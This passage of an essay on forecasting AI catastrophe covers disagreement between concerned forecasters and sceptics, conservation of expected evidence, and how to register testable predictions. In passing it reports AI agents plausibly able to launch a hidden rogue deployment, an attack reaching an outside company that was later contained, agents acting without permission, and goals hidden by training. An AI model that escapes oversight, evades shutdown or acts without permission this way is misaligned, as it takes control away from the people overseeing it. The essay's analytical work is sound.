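| Chance of catastrophe in 2023 | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would narrow the gap by an average of 1.2 points, from 22.7 to 21.5. Weighting the two gaps directly by the combined 22% chance of a yes gives a reduction of about 1.0 point.

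Even this small convergence happens only if METR does not find the capabilities. If it does find them, Yael becomes more worried and Blake hardly changes, so they end further apart. Blake's small reaction is not typical of sceptics. The median sceptic's risk estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% after such a finding, but that sceptic gives the finding only a 1% chance.

A better crux may still exist. The project involved only 22 people, most of the differences between questions could have been due to chance, and nobody asked participants how they would respond if several surprising things happened together. Still, the results suggest that the equal-untestability reply is close to the truth for these two groups, at least until 2030.

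### Whether the crux has been met

By the end of its March to June 2026 reporting period, METR had found capabilities close to those in the question, but not enough to answer it yes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used inside their own companies. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), those agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge.

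The crux is about models operating in the wild, while METR studied agents inside the companies. METR found only that the agents could "plausibly" start a small hidden deployment, which is weaker than finding that they can. Starting one also doesn't show that they could keep it going once people tried to shut it down. The attack on Hugging Face reached an outside company, but OpenAI contained the agents, so it doesn't show that they could evade deactivation either.

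The question therefore remains open until the end of 2030, although a yes now looks more likely than it did in 2023. Suppose the news raised Yael's estimate of the chance of a yes to 60% and Blake's to 40%, and had no other effect on their views. Yael's estimate of the chance of catastrophe would rise to 26%, while Blake's would still be about 0.2%. The participants chose the question because it might bring the groups closer to agreement, but the early evidence may be widening the gap between Yael's and Blake's estimates.

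### Conservation of expected evidence

Under conservation of expected evidence, a person's present credence must equal the average of the credences she expects to have later, weighted by their probability. Yael's answers follow this rule. If she weights her two possible future credences by how likely she thinks each is, she gets 0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4%, or 22.9%, which was her credence at the start.

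The rule allows someone to predict which way her confidence will probably move. In a 2023 essay on changing his mind about AI risk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open a newspaper. Her confidence will very probably rise to 100%, but that is no reason to move to 100% now, because the 1% chance of dropping to zero balances the likely rise.

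He gives a similar example, from the AI researcher Katja Grace, about a passenger in a boat on a river. The passenger thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and a 10% chance that the waterfall, if there is one, is big enough to kill her, so her risk is 8%. If there is no waterfall, she will learn this from a sign after one mile. She will therefore probably pass that point without seeing a sign, and her risk will rise to 10%. Someone who thinks that AI will probably become powerful and will probably be safe can likewise expect to grow more worried for a while. But if the passenger's estimate jumps to 50% at the one-mile point, she must have evidence besides the missing sign, or her first estimate was wrong.

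The same rule limits how much anyone can expect their credence to change. The chance that a credence will ever grow to x times its present size can be at most 1/x, since otherwise the average future credence would be higher than the present one. A sceptic at 0.12% can give at most a 12% chance to ever reaching 1%. Someone who is 99% sure of catastrophe gives survival a 1% chance, so he can give at most a 10% chance to evidence ever bringing him down to 90%.

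In 2021, Carlsmith gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then. Together these figures implied that if he lived to see such systems, he would be about 92% sure that people would survive them. He realized he would be much more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate of the chance of catastrophe. He thinks it is better to admit that the first number was wrong than to defend it for consistency.

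He also recalls hearing someone worried about AI say that he would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical arguments for being reassured. This breaks the rule, because if seeing misbehaviour would raise a forecaster's credence, looking properly and finding none must lower it. The same applies to the six examples in Yudkowsky and Soares's appendix. They support the theory only if a clean record would have counted against it, in which case its supporters can say by how much.

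### A registered test

A forecaster can show she is following the rule by publishing in advance how she will update on either result. Suppose she gives a 30% probability to the claim that current training methods hide dangerous goals without removing them, so that the goals return in more capable systems. Company A has trained a model to respect certain limits and plans a successor with ten times the computing power. She predicts that independent testers will find the successor breaking those limits in situations its training didn't cover.

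She gives this a 70% chance if the claim is true. She still gives it 40% if the claim is false, because ordinary carelessness in training could produce the same result.

| Result | Chance beforehand | Her credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction passes | 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 49% | 0.21/0.49 = 43% |
| The prediction fails | 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 51% | 0.09/0.51 = 18% |

The credences after a pass and after a fail, weighted by the chance of each result, average 30%, which is the current credence. An advocate who plans to raise his credence to 43% after a pass but keep it at 30% after a fail has an expected credence of 36%, so he expects an increase on average even though he hasn't seen the result yet.

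Readers who start from a different probability can use the same likelihoods. A pass multiplies anyone's odds by 1.75, and a fail halves them. A sceptic who starts at 10% would move to 16% after a pass or 5% after a fail. If company A never builds the successor, nobody's estimate changes.

### What to write down before the date

The forecaster needs to record the claim under test, the conditions that must hold, the likelihoods, the rival views and the update she promises to make. She needs to include the rival views because a result that they also predict is no evidence for her claim. She should also name a judge, so that neither side can redefine success later.

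One unresolved question from the 2023 project is whether, by 2030, the computing power needed to match the best performance on a leading benchmark will fall a hundredfold within a single month. Both groups thought such a drop would be a sign that AI had learned to improve itself. The concerned group's median probability was about 15%, and the sceptics' was 2%. The table gives an example of how a forecaster could register this question as a test of the rapid-takeoff claim.

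| To write down | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Automated AI research will lead to a rapid takeoff (credence 20%) |
| Prediction | A hundredfold drop within one month on a named benchmark, by 31 December 2030 |
| Judge | A named outside panel with access to companies' training records |
| Condition | No deliberate slowdown that halts frontier training at most leading companies for more than six months in total |
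| Likelihoods | 15% if the claim is true, 1% if it is false |
| Rival views | AI speeds up research only gradually, or progress stalls |
| Promised update | To 79% if it happens, to 18% if it doesn't, no change if it is void |

The date entry fixes an ambiguity in the original wording, where "by 2030" could mean the start or the end of that year. The panel is included because companies often keep their training costs secret.

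Writing out the update also shows that this test is lopsided. Success would be very strong evidence for the claim, but failure would lower the forecaster's credence by only two percentage points, because a rapid takeoff could easily begin after 2030 or take another form. If she registers only tests like this one, she puts her claim at almost no risk. She could add an easier milestone, such as a tenfold drop within three months, and give it a 50% chance if the claim is true and 10% if it is false. Missing that milestone would lower her credence from 20% to 12%.

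The condition matters because companies have already begun to slow down. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. In September, the Associated Press reported a broader pause, which OpenAI said would last until it was confident it had additional safeguards.

A two-week pause at one company would hardly affect a forecast that runs to the end of 2030, so the prediction in the table would still count. An open-ended pause that spread to other leading companies could void it. A three-month pause would matter much more to a forecast for 2027, because it would take up a quarter of that year. Lifland and colleagues made their forecast of a superhuman AI researcher conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down. Taken literally, that condition means any pause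 would void the forecast, so the forecaster needs to set a threshold for which pauses count before the date passes. Otherwise, she can use the pauses to excuse any failure.

If a forecast assumes no slowdown in AI development and one occurs, the forecaster has to void the forecast whether or not it came true. Otherwise she will keep only the results she likes. But a slowdown should void only the forecasts it affects. When OpenAI shelves a product, it delays what the public can see but need not delay research inside the company, so it shouldn't void a forecast about the company's internal efficiency.

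Even when a speed forecast is void, events can still provide evidence about the rest of the threat model. For example, OpenAI paused training after noticing that its agents had acted without permission, which is weak evidence against the oversight claim.
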